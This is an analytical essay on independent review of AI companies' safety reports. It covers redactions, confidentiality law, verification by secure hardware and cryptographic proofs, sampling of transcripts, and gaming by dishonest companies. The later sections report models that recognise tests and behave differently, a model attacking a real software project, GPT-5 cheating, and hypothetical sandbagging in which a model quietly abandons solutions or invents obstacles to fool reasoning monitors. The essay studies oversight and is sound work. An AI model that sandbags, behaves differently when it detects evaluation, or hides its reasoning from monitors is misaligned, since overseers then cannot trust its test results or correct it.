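| Trade secrets | Regulators, and reviewers with no ties to a competitor | Ranges, the direction of an effect, older figures |
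| Test questions lose their value once public | The evaluator, and sometimes not the company | Number and type of questions, scores, a retired example |
| Personal data | The few people who need the names | Totals, job types, anonymous comments |
| Classified material | Officials and staff with clearance | That a classified test took place, if the government agrees |

Attack details justify the strictest secrecy, but they usually make up a small part of a report. A list of the steps where a model failed would show an attacker where to look for other help, while the average number of failures would not.

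Trade secrets are harder to judge because almost any fact about how a company trains its models has some value to a competitor. That value usually falls quickly, so a company could publish many of the withheld passages a year later with little harm to its business. Promising to do so would discourage it from making cuts it would be embarrassed to explain. The company could also publish a way around a model's safeguards after fixing the flaw, but a recipe for a virus stays dangerous.

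Secret test questions may need to be kept from the company itself, because they could end up in a model's training data. The US government's classified cyber benchmark avoids this problem, but the public learns nothing from it.

Protecting personal data rarely justifies a long cut. A company might remove a disagreement along with the name of the person who disagreed, and readers would want to know about the disagreement. The report can say, "One of the three staff who reviewed this result thought the model had passed the threshold," without identifying anyone to an outsider.

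### How to make a cut

A company that wants readers to trust its redactions could follow this procedure:

1. Write the full version first, and give it to the reviewer before cutting anything.
2. Mark each cut where it falls, with its approximate length.
3. State the reason for each cut, using a short fixed list like the one above.
4. Summarise what is missing, including whether it makes the risk look higher or lower.
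5. Have the reviewer compare the two versions and say publicly whether any cut is material.
6. Keep the full version, and set a date for reconsidering each cut.

Suppose the full report on the invented trial with 20 biologists says, "Four protocols contained no critical failures. All four participants had used the model in the same way to check their work." A third sentence describes the method. A good public version would keep the first sentence and replace the other two with "[Two sentences cut: how these participants used the model. Reason: could help an attacker. This evidence makes us more concerned.]" This is better than cutting the whole passage, which a careless editor might do because it could help an attacker.

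Even that note reveals to an attacker that a useful method exists. If the company considers this too dangerous, it can shorten the note and let the reviewer confirm that the missing part is material.

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether a redaction was material.

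A company can also avoid a visible redaction by leaving evidence out of the report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines a report from which Anthropic redacted five passages. Anthropic also gave METR a private supplement with an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and details of a staff survey. METR did not review the decision to leave that evidence out of the report. A reviewer asked to approve redactions should also ask for a list of relevant documents that the report doesn't use.

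### The four tests of 2025

The Summer 2025 sabotage report is a good example of restrained redaction. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the version with cuts, and asked it to comment publicly on four things:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic cut, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
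- **Materiality:** whether any cut bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the text, so readers knew the rest was intact.

Anthropic said it withheld material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the withheld material fit these categories and that competitors could plausibly benefit from it. On balance, METR thought publishing any of it would have done little for transparency or safety, or even made things worse.

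METR found two material cuts, which concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This evidence affected how capable METR thought Opus 4 was, and whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR considered it appropriate to withhold the figures.

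So readers learned what kind of evidence was missing and which claims it supported, but they still had to trust METR about what it showed. METR in turn had to trust Anthropic about the compute estimate, which it couldn't directly verify. Relying on trust seems tolerable for a claim with plenty of other support, such as public test results and months of ordinary use.

The materiality test is worded too narrowly, since it covers only cuts that bear on a disagreement. A reviewer who agrees with the company because of secret evidence should say that too. METR did so here, although the test doesn't require it.

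### The assessment of November 2026

Redactions mattered much more in METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories it had announced in October for embedded evaluators. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

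METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". To account for the cuts that mattered to its conclusions, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

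A table like this shows how much information is missing, but not what it is. By 2025 standards, the scope was large and the cuts were significant. The reason for the cuts was plausible, but the main dispute is whether it justified cutting so much.

Readers can still check part of the case that progress has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

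All of these figures are above 1, so a reader can fairly believe that progress has accelerated. Whether it has doubled is much less clear from the public evidence. The scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic did allow METR to use, made a difference here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

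The cause of the current acceleration is harder to check. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI, and called this substantially uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They now all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They had other reasons too, but a guess that outsiders can't check has clearly influenced public forecasts.

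Readers have the least information about whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

METR also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. This is a good reason to show the full report to at least one other team, such as UK AISI or the EU's AI Office, even if the public never sees it.

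### A threshold of two

A small difference in wording can matter when a result is close to a threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, for example, a model crosses one of the company's warning lines when overall progress is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly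 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may well have been true, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, and the private version doesn't support that. Publishing "close to 2, and possibly above it" would have given competitors very little useful information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

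In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has now crossed it, based on her reading of METR's November assessment. She works at METR but did not see the full assessment, so she had the same evidence as the public on this question.

### Parliament asks for the full report

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, gave Anthropic a week to hand over the full assessment or explain each redaction. White refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and called the loss of outside verification a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She did not explain the redactions individually.

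Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is right. Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive on safety as well as commercial grounds, because if AI is dangerously speeding up research at one company, publishing the method could spread the problem to others. But it only justifies withholding the evidence from people who might use or leak it. Awkwardly, the case for secrecy will also usually be strongest for the most alarming evidence, because the more AI accelerates research, the more valuable the details become to competitors.

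A parliamentary committee might not be able to keep such material safe, and few MPs could interpret it. Anthropic could reasonably offer to let a few members and a technical adviser read it in a secure room, or let UK AISI read it and brief the committee. Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

### What the law keeps confidential

Companies often worry that a document they give to a government will become public. The law usually protects them well, though the protection depends on how the government got the document.

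In the United States, anyone can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Of the act's nine exemptions, the most important for companies is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. The company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Agencies normally warn a company before they release its information, so it has time to object or sue.

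Exemption 4 would probably cover a company's own test results, but it less clearly covers CAISI's findings, since the government produces those. Other exemptions cover personal privacy and the three grounds on which the government withheld its voluntary AI framework. An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

The Defense Production Act, which supported President Biden's compulsory reporting scheme, gives stronger protection. If a company provides information under the act's information-gathering powers and asks for it to be kept confidential, officials cannot disclose it unless the president decides that withholding it is against the interests of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The scheme ended in January 2025, so a company that voluntarily gives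 CAISI its results can't assume it has this protection and should get written terms.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't stop them from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. The public can still request documents under the EU's general access law, but that law's exception for commercial interests applies unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

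California exempts reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees protected by SB 53 from its public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

Under these rules, the possibility that the government will publish test results is a weak excuse for withholding them from officials. The rules do much less to prevent theft, and they don't help the public learn which documents deserved protection.

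### The reviewer's side

An external reviewer normally signs a *non-disclosure agreement*, a contract not to reveal what it learns. The agreement should define what is confidential and for how long. It should let the reviewer disclose that the review took place, whether anything was cut from the public version, and whether any cut was material. Otherwise, a reviewer could find that a public report was misleading and be unable to warn readers.

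The agreement should also let the reviewer report serious dangers to a regulator. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers certain employees, so an outside reviewer probably can't rely on it.

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and chat channels with their level. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model can know which company made it, what it can do, or when the evaluation will happen. New employees get individual training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions.

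Many of the leaks METR worries about are mundane. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what an employee knows. Even confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model is a leak, because someone who asks about several models can infer that METR has access to the one it won't discuss.

METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. This is necessary, but it means that as evaluators get better access, the people who know most about frontier models become less free to join the public debate about them. Cotra could write about the November assessment partly because she hadn't worked on it.

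Good rules don't guarantee good security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. They used credits worth about $600,000 (The Hacker News, 2026). In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed.

METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. Losing a key to an unreleased model with weakened safeguards would have been far more serious.

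METR deserves some credit for publishing this, since a reviewer that hides its own incidents is in a poor position to criticise companies for doing the same. Still, a company is entitled to ask about a reviewer's security before sharing anything. The company could often reduce the risk by letting the reviewer read the most sensitive documents on the company's own computers, provided that it doesn't monitor the reviewer's notes.

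### Proving a result without showing the inputs

If a government has secret test questions and a company has a secret model, one side normally has to show the other its secret before anyone can run the test. Two kinds of technology could avoid this.

The first is *secure hardware*, chips that can isolate a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's owner. The company and the government agree on the program that will run the test. The chip then produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, identifying the exact program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement, then sends its secret encrypted. The program runs the test inside the isolated area and releases only what the two sides agreed to, such as a score.

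This usually slows a large model only slightly, and companies can already buy AI chips with the feature. Trials have been limited so far. The non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI, but it used a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones.

The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever holds the machine. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from such systems by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. A company testing its own model in its own data centre would have the physical access to do the same, so a neutral site would be better.

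The second approach is a *cryptographic proof*, which relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to a different model. When the model answers a question, the company computes a proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

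Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that produces such proofs. Its proofs are zkSNARKs, which are short and need no back-and-forth between the two sides. Anthropic suggests that proofs like these could help verify whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve is an open-source prototype whose proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computation as an ordinary reply, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prototype handled Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens (word fragments) per second on one Nvidia H100 chip.

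That overhead may be manageable for a safety test, though it would be far too high for a chatbot with millions of users. A benchmark of 1,000 questions, each answered ten times at 2,000 tokens per answer, would produce 20 million tokens. One chip generating 110 tokens per second would need about 50 hours. A larger model would take longer, and a test in which an AI agent works for days could produce many times more text.

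| | Secure hardware | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | An agreed program ran on the chip and produced this result | A reply came from the committed model |
| What you have to trust | The chip's maker and the machine's physical security | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
| Cost | Usually a small slowdown | 70 to 95 times the computation, for FlashProve |
| How far trials have gone | Commercial chips; a pilot evaluation with stand-ins | Open-source prototype on an open model |

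To prove a test score, a company would also have to commit to the questions and prove that it had graded every answer by the agreed rule. This is easy to imagine for multiple-choice questions and much harder when biologists do the grading. The company could run the test ten times and publish a proof of only the lowest score, unless it had announced the number of runs beforehand. If the test is badly designed, the score is weak evidence even with a perfect proof.

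Neither technology would have helped readers of METR's November assessment much. Anthropic could perhaps have proved that the benchmark scores of its unreleased models were genuine. But METR also relied on interviews, staff numbers and forecasts, and a proof can show only that someone did a calculation correctly on the data provided, not that the data were accurate.

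## What a review can and cannot verify

A safety report makes several kinds of claim, and a reviewer who can confirm one kind may be unable to confirm another. For example, a cryptographic proof of a test score would leave most of the report unchecked. The table lists the kinds of claim, roughly from easiest to hardest to confirm.

| Claim | Access the reviewer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
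| The arithmetic is right | The report and the raw scores | The raw scores may be wrong |
| The evidence supports the conclusion | The full report, with the wording of tests and surveys | The reviewer may lack the expertise to spot a gap |
| The company ran the tests as described | Transcripts and grading records that the reviewer selects | The company may not have listed every run |
| Elicitation was strong enough | The model, the company's best prompts and tools, and plenty of time | Somebody may find a better method later |
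| The report leaves out nothing important | Internal documents, logs and staff | Nobody at the company may know about the problem |
| The tested model is the one in use | Fingerprints of the weights, and deployment records | New filters, tools or instructions may change what the model does |
| The model behaved normally under test | The model's reasoning and internals, and records of ordinary use | The model may recognise a test without writing that down |

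The order isn't strict. The sixth claim would be much easier to check if companies routinely published fingerprints of their models, but no amount of access can completely settle the fifth claim.

### Sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is mostly about the second claim. Anthropic had argued in three steps that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. First, the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was not close to fully automating AI research. Second, AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, so it could serve as an early proxy for them. Third, if the model could not fully automate research, the risk was low.

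Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the first step relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The employees were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". That answer covered both a 45% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so even if all 16 had chosen it immediately, readers would have learned only that each of them put the chance below 50%.

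Anthropic explained that the five who first gave a different answer had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up messages, and found nothing in them to suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 could also have misread the question, in a way that understated the risk.

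The system card suggested that all five had changed their answers, but one of them never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary: 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. Counting mistakes are normally the easiest to find, but only someone with access to Anthropic's private correspondence could have found this one.

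METR thought the survey's wording might also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", a stricter level of safeguards under Anthropic's policy, and it described staff's answers as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated this issue minor.

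A greater concern was whether people can judge the usefulness of AI at all. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Anthropic's staff had a harder task, because they had to guess how good a fairly new model would become with tools nobody had built yet.

The third step of the argument had a problem that a better survey would not have fixed, which is that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster. METR therefore said it was uncertain whether a lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low. It thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for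 this, and METR lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible account of it doing so. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

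"METR agrees that the risk is very low" is a true but misleading summary of the review, which was reassuring about Opus 4.6 but worrying about the process Anthropic used to assess it. The same survey could easily have led to the same sentence in the risk report even if the model had been considerably more capable. Reviewers of an unreleased model also can't rely on evidence from months of public use.

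METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue from its updated review after Anthropic indicated that it would correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. These corrections made the report more accurate but did not make the survey more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer such as "<1% chance" or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as its research spending and how quickly its algorithms become more efficient.

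### The next report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used an updated threshold for automated research, based on whether progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. This is a better question than whether a model could replace a junior colleague. It covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had said was missing from the previous report, and a company can answer it partly with measurements.

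METR also had much better evidence this time. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave it data on several stages of training and on the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with relevant staff.

In November METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion when the evidence was weak, and partly disagreed when it was stronger. This can happen because a reviewer can dispute a claim as precise as "less than two", whereas nobody could show that the survey's respondents were wrong, since "below 50%" allows for almost anything. Companies that make precise claims will therefore tend to get more criticism, and readers should allow for this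 when comparing them.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Cotra notes that the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra's analysis also shows how an outsider can check a claim by estimating the same quantity another way. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. METR has doubts about such reports, but Cotra checks the number by asking how large the speed-up would have to be if overall progress had doubled. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so researchers would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become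 harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to around ten times.

The two numbers are surprisingly close, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the exponent would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the range would be about three to five times, before the adjustment for harder ideas. The match is therefore only mild evidence that the staff reports are about right.

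### Checking a sample of transcripts

A reviewer who thinks the argument is sound still has to ask whether the company ran its tests as described. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model and its reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. This approach is reasonable for a quick preliminary assessment, but METR could not have noticed an incorrect score unless the score looked implausible or conflicted with other information.

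Reviewers can rerun some of the company's benchmarks. If ten of the 212 scores were wrong, rerunning 20 benchmarks chosen at random would catch at least one wrong score about 64% of the time. But rerunning 20 benchmarks is a lot of work for a small team, and checking how the company graded its existing transcripts is usually less work.

Suppose the company gave the wrong grade to 2% of a large set of transcripts. Each randomly chosen transcript then has a 98% chance of being correctly graded, and the chance that all *n* transcripts in a sample are correct is 0.98ⁿ. The reviewer wants this to be no more than 5%, so that the chance of finding at least one error is 95%. Solving 0.98ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so the reviewer needs 149 transcripts. (This is the "0 out of 50" calculation from earlier in reverse.)

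The total number of transcripts hardly matters if it is large. A sample of 149 works about as well for a million transcripts as for ten thousand. The reviewer needs somewhat fewer for a small set, around 129 for 500 transcripts.

A sample of 149 is enough only if the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who spots half of them needs 299. Recognising errors in a virology trial may require an expert who can tell a subtle mistake in a protocol from an unusual but workable step. The time needed also depends on the length of each transcript. Checking 149 multiple-choice answers takes an afternoon, while reading 149 records that each cover two days of an agent's work could take months.

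The EU's code of practice requires only five random samples for each relevant evaluation. If 2% of samples are graded incorrectly, the chance that a set of five includes an error is just under 10%. The samples show officials what the test looks like, but they are almost useless for checking the grading.

Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats shows how much a sample can miss. According to The Next Web, 378 of the 1,197 high-risk transcripts came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read only 30 of those 378, chosen at random, and found nothing clearly concerning. Even if 34 of the 378 had been concerning, there was about a 5% chance that the sample would include none of them. Reading all 378 would have been a fairly small job compared with what was at stake.

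These numbers are valid only if every transcript has the same chance of selection, which isn't true when the company chooses the sample. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts have the wrong grade, a dishonest company could draw the whole sample from the 9,800 with the right grade. The reviewer would then find no errors in a sample of 149 or even 5,000, and the larger sample would make the false reassurance more convincing.

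An honest company can cause the same problem by accident. An engineer asked for "a representative set" might leave out runs that crashed or hit a time limit, and early runs stored in a different folder. Those are also the runs that an automated grader is most likely to have graded incorrectly.

The company should first give the reviewer a complete numbered list of runs, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript. The reviewer should then draw random numbers and ask for the matching transcripts. The fingerprints stop the company from editing a transcript after learning that the reviewer wants it. Because runs missing from the list can't be sampled, the reviewer should also compare the list's length with something the testing team doesn't control, such as the company's records of computing use.

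### Elicitation, omissions and updates

A reviewer can show that a company's elicitation was too weak by getting a higher score. Failing to get one proves much less, especially when the reviewer has ten days and the company has had months. A reviewer can also look at how the score rose as the company added better prompts, more tools and more attempts. If the score was still climbing when the company stopped, the test did not reach the model's limit. Progress has also made it harder to check whether elicitation was strong enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a recent METR update that as models quickly get better at the skills AI research needs, evaluators find those skills more difficult to measure.

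Omissions are hard to find because a reviewer usually learns about them by asking, and people can only disclose what they know. If someone had asked Anthropic early in 2026 whether its biological-weapons filters covered its contractors, the company would probably have said yes, honestly but incorrectly. It discovered the gap itself and has since corrected its February risk report, concluding that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". For important safeguards, reviewers should therefore ask for logs showing the safeguard was on, and treat a written assurance as second best.

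The model in use may also differ from the one the company tested. According to METR's review, Anthropic argued in its Summer 2025 report that its assessment also applied to some future models within a specified scope. Some rule like this is necessary because companies update their models too often for reviewers to examine every version. But reviewers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so someone has to check later that each new model falls within the scope. Fingerprints would reveal a change in the weights, but not a change in the filters or tools, or an instruction like the one that might have made Fable 5 perform badly on AI research without telling users.

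### When the model recognises a test

The last claim in the table is the only one for which the reviewer has to worry about the model as well as the company. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. The model may behave differently during the test, much as drivers usually slow down when they see a police car, so the results may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

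One way to notice that a model suspects it is being tested is to read its reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests. Monitors typically include a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning, so the same trend could make such suspicion harder to detect.

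Evaluation awareness could weaken a result considerably. Suppose a company runs 1,000 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It sees no bad behaviour, but in 960 of the runs the model considered that it might be in a test. If every run counts as evidence about ordinary use, the company can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in less than 0.3% of similar situations. If only the other 40 runs count, that bound rises to about 7%. Those 40 runs are also probably unusual in some way, since the model suspected a test in nearly all the others.

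This is the pessimistic reading. A model that considers it might be in a test isn't necessarily sure of it, and an unsure model may behave well just in case. A model might also suspect a test during much of its ordinary work, in which case it should behave similarly in both settings. Reviewers most need to know whether the model can tell tests from real use, and they can't determine that from the 960 runs without a matching figure for real use.

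In a study in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found some evidence that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment evaluations and show its full ability in capability evaluations, so the company would report excellent results on both.

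It is hard for a reviewer to tell why a newer model behaves better. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's testing, Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. If two organisations with close access to the models can't agree on this, a reviewer with a few weeks and a written report is unlikely to settle it.

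Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which weakens the excuse that it believed the attacks were harmless. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

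Reviewers should therefore treat a failed alignment test as a serious warning but a passed one as only weak reassurance. A company could strengthen that reassurance by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar real tasks, and giving the reviewer both sets of records. Anthropic's August report candidly lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but it leaves readers to decide how much to discount the results.

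### Models that quietly do worse work

A model can also sandbag, which makes it look less capable than it is. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, another AI model reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that it also exposed many cases of GPT-5 cheating. OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

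That method depends on the model writing down what it is doing. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. It could refuse openly, but it could also abandon working solutions or invent obstacles without mentioning its doubts. A monitor reading its reasoning might then see only a model struggling with a hard task.

The same could happen in a test of dangerous capabilities. A model with doubts about bioweapons research might hold back on a bioweapons test, and the company would report a reassuringly low score.

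OpenAI found the gap by giving the model matched tasks with different stated purposes, and reviewers could ask for the same comparison. A tester needs about 490 independent graded items for each stated purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual significance level. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual number would be higher. A virology trial with 28 people would be too small to reliably detect an effect of this size.

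Companies also increasingly use models to do the checking. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read its contractors' messages, and its August report includes Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment risk. This is worth doing because a model can read far more than any person. But a reviewer should ask for a human check of a random sample of transcripts, including some that the model did not flag, because staff who read only the flagged ones can find false alarms but not problems the model missed.

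### If the company is dishonest

METR says its reviews assume good faith. After its Summer 2025 review, METR said it had to assume Anthropic was answering honestly about many claims, and that METR's review practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them.

A company could game a review without lying outright. It could run a test five times and report only the best result, answer a broad question narrowly, deliver the difficult documents two days before the deadline, or choose a reviewer known to be lenient. The four main remedies address different problems.

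Staff interviews require few resources and can reveal what the documents leave out. They work best on topics that many employees know about. If only three people know that an early test went badly, a reviewer who picks ten names from a list of hundreds will probably miss all three. Employees often own shares in the company and may reasonably worry about who will hear what they said.

Whistleblower channels solve the selection problem because the person with the information comes forward. They put very little burden on the company unless there is something to report. But people can report a false statement only if they have seen it and know it is false. METR's request that Anthropic show employees its checklist answers was therefore a good idea, and a company could do the same with the draft of every risk report, along with a confidential way to contact the reviewer. This would not have helped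 with the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, since apparently nobody who knew about it had connected it to the company's answer.

Embedded reviewers can follow up on things that nobody thought to report. The commitment Gyges quotes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, so embedded reviewers might be able to see how a model acquired a tendency to behave well in tests. Of the four remedies, embedding reviewers is the best for catching omissions and confirming which model is in use. It also depends most on the company's continued goodwill, at least until a government or a fixed contract protects the reviewers' position.

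Penalties give a company a reason to be honest only if someone is likely to discover its dishonesty. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue faces a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion for giving incorrect information. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is $150 million, or roughly a day's revenue, which it might accept to avoid a long delay to a flagship model. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would deter as much as multiplying the fine by five, and is probably easier to achieve politically. Penalties therefore work much better when combined with whistleblowers and random checks, which make discovery more likely.

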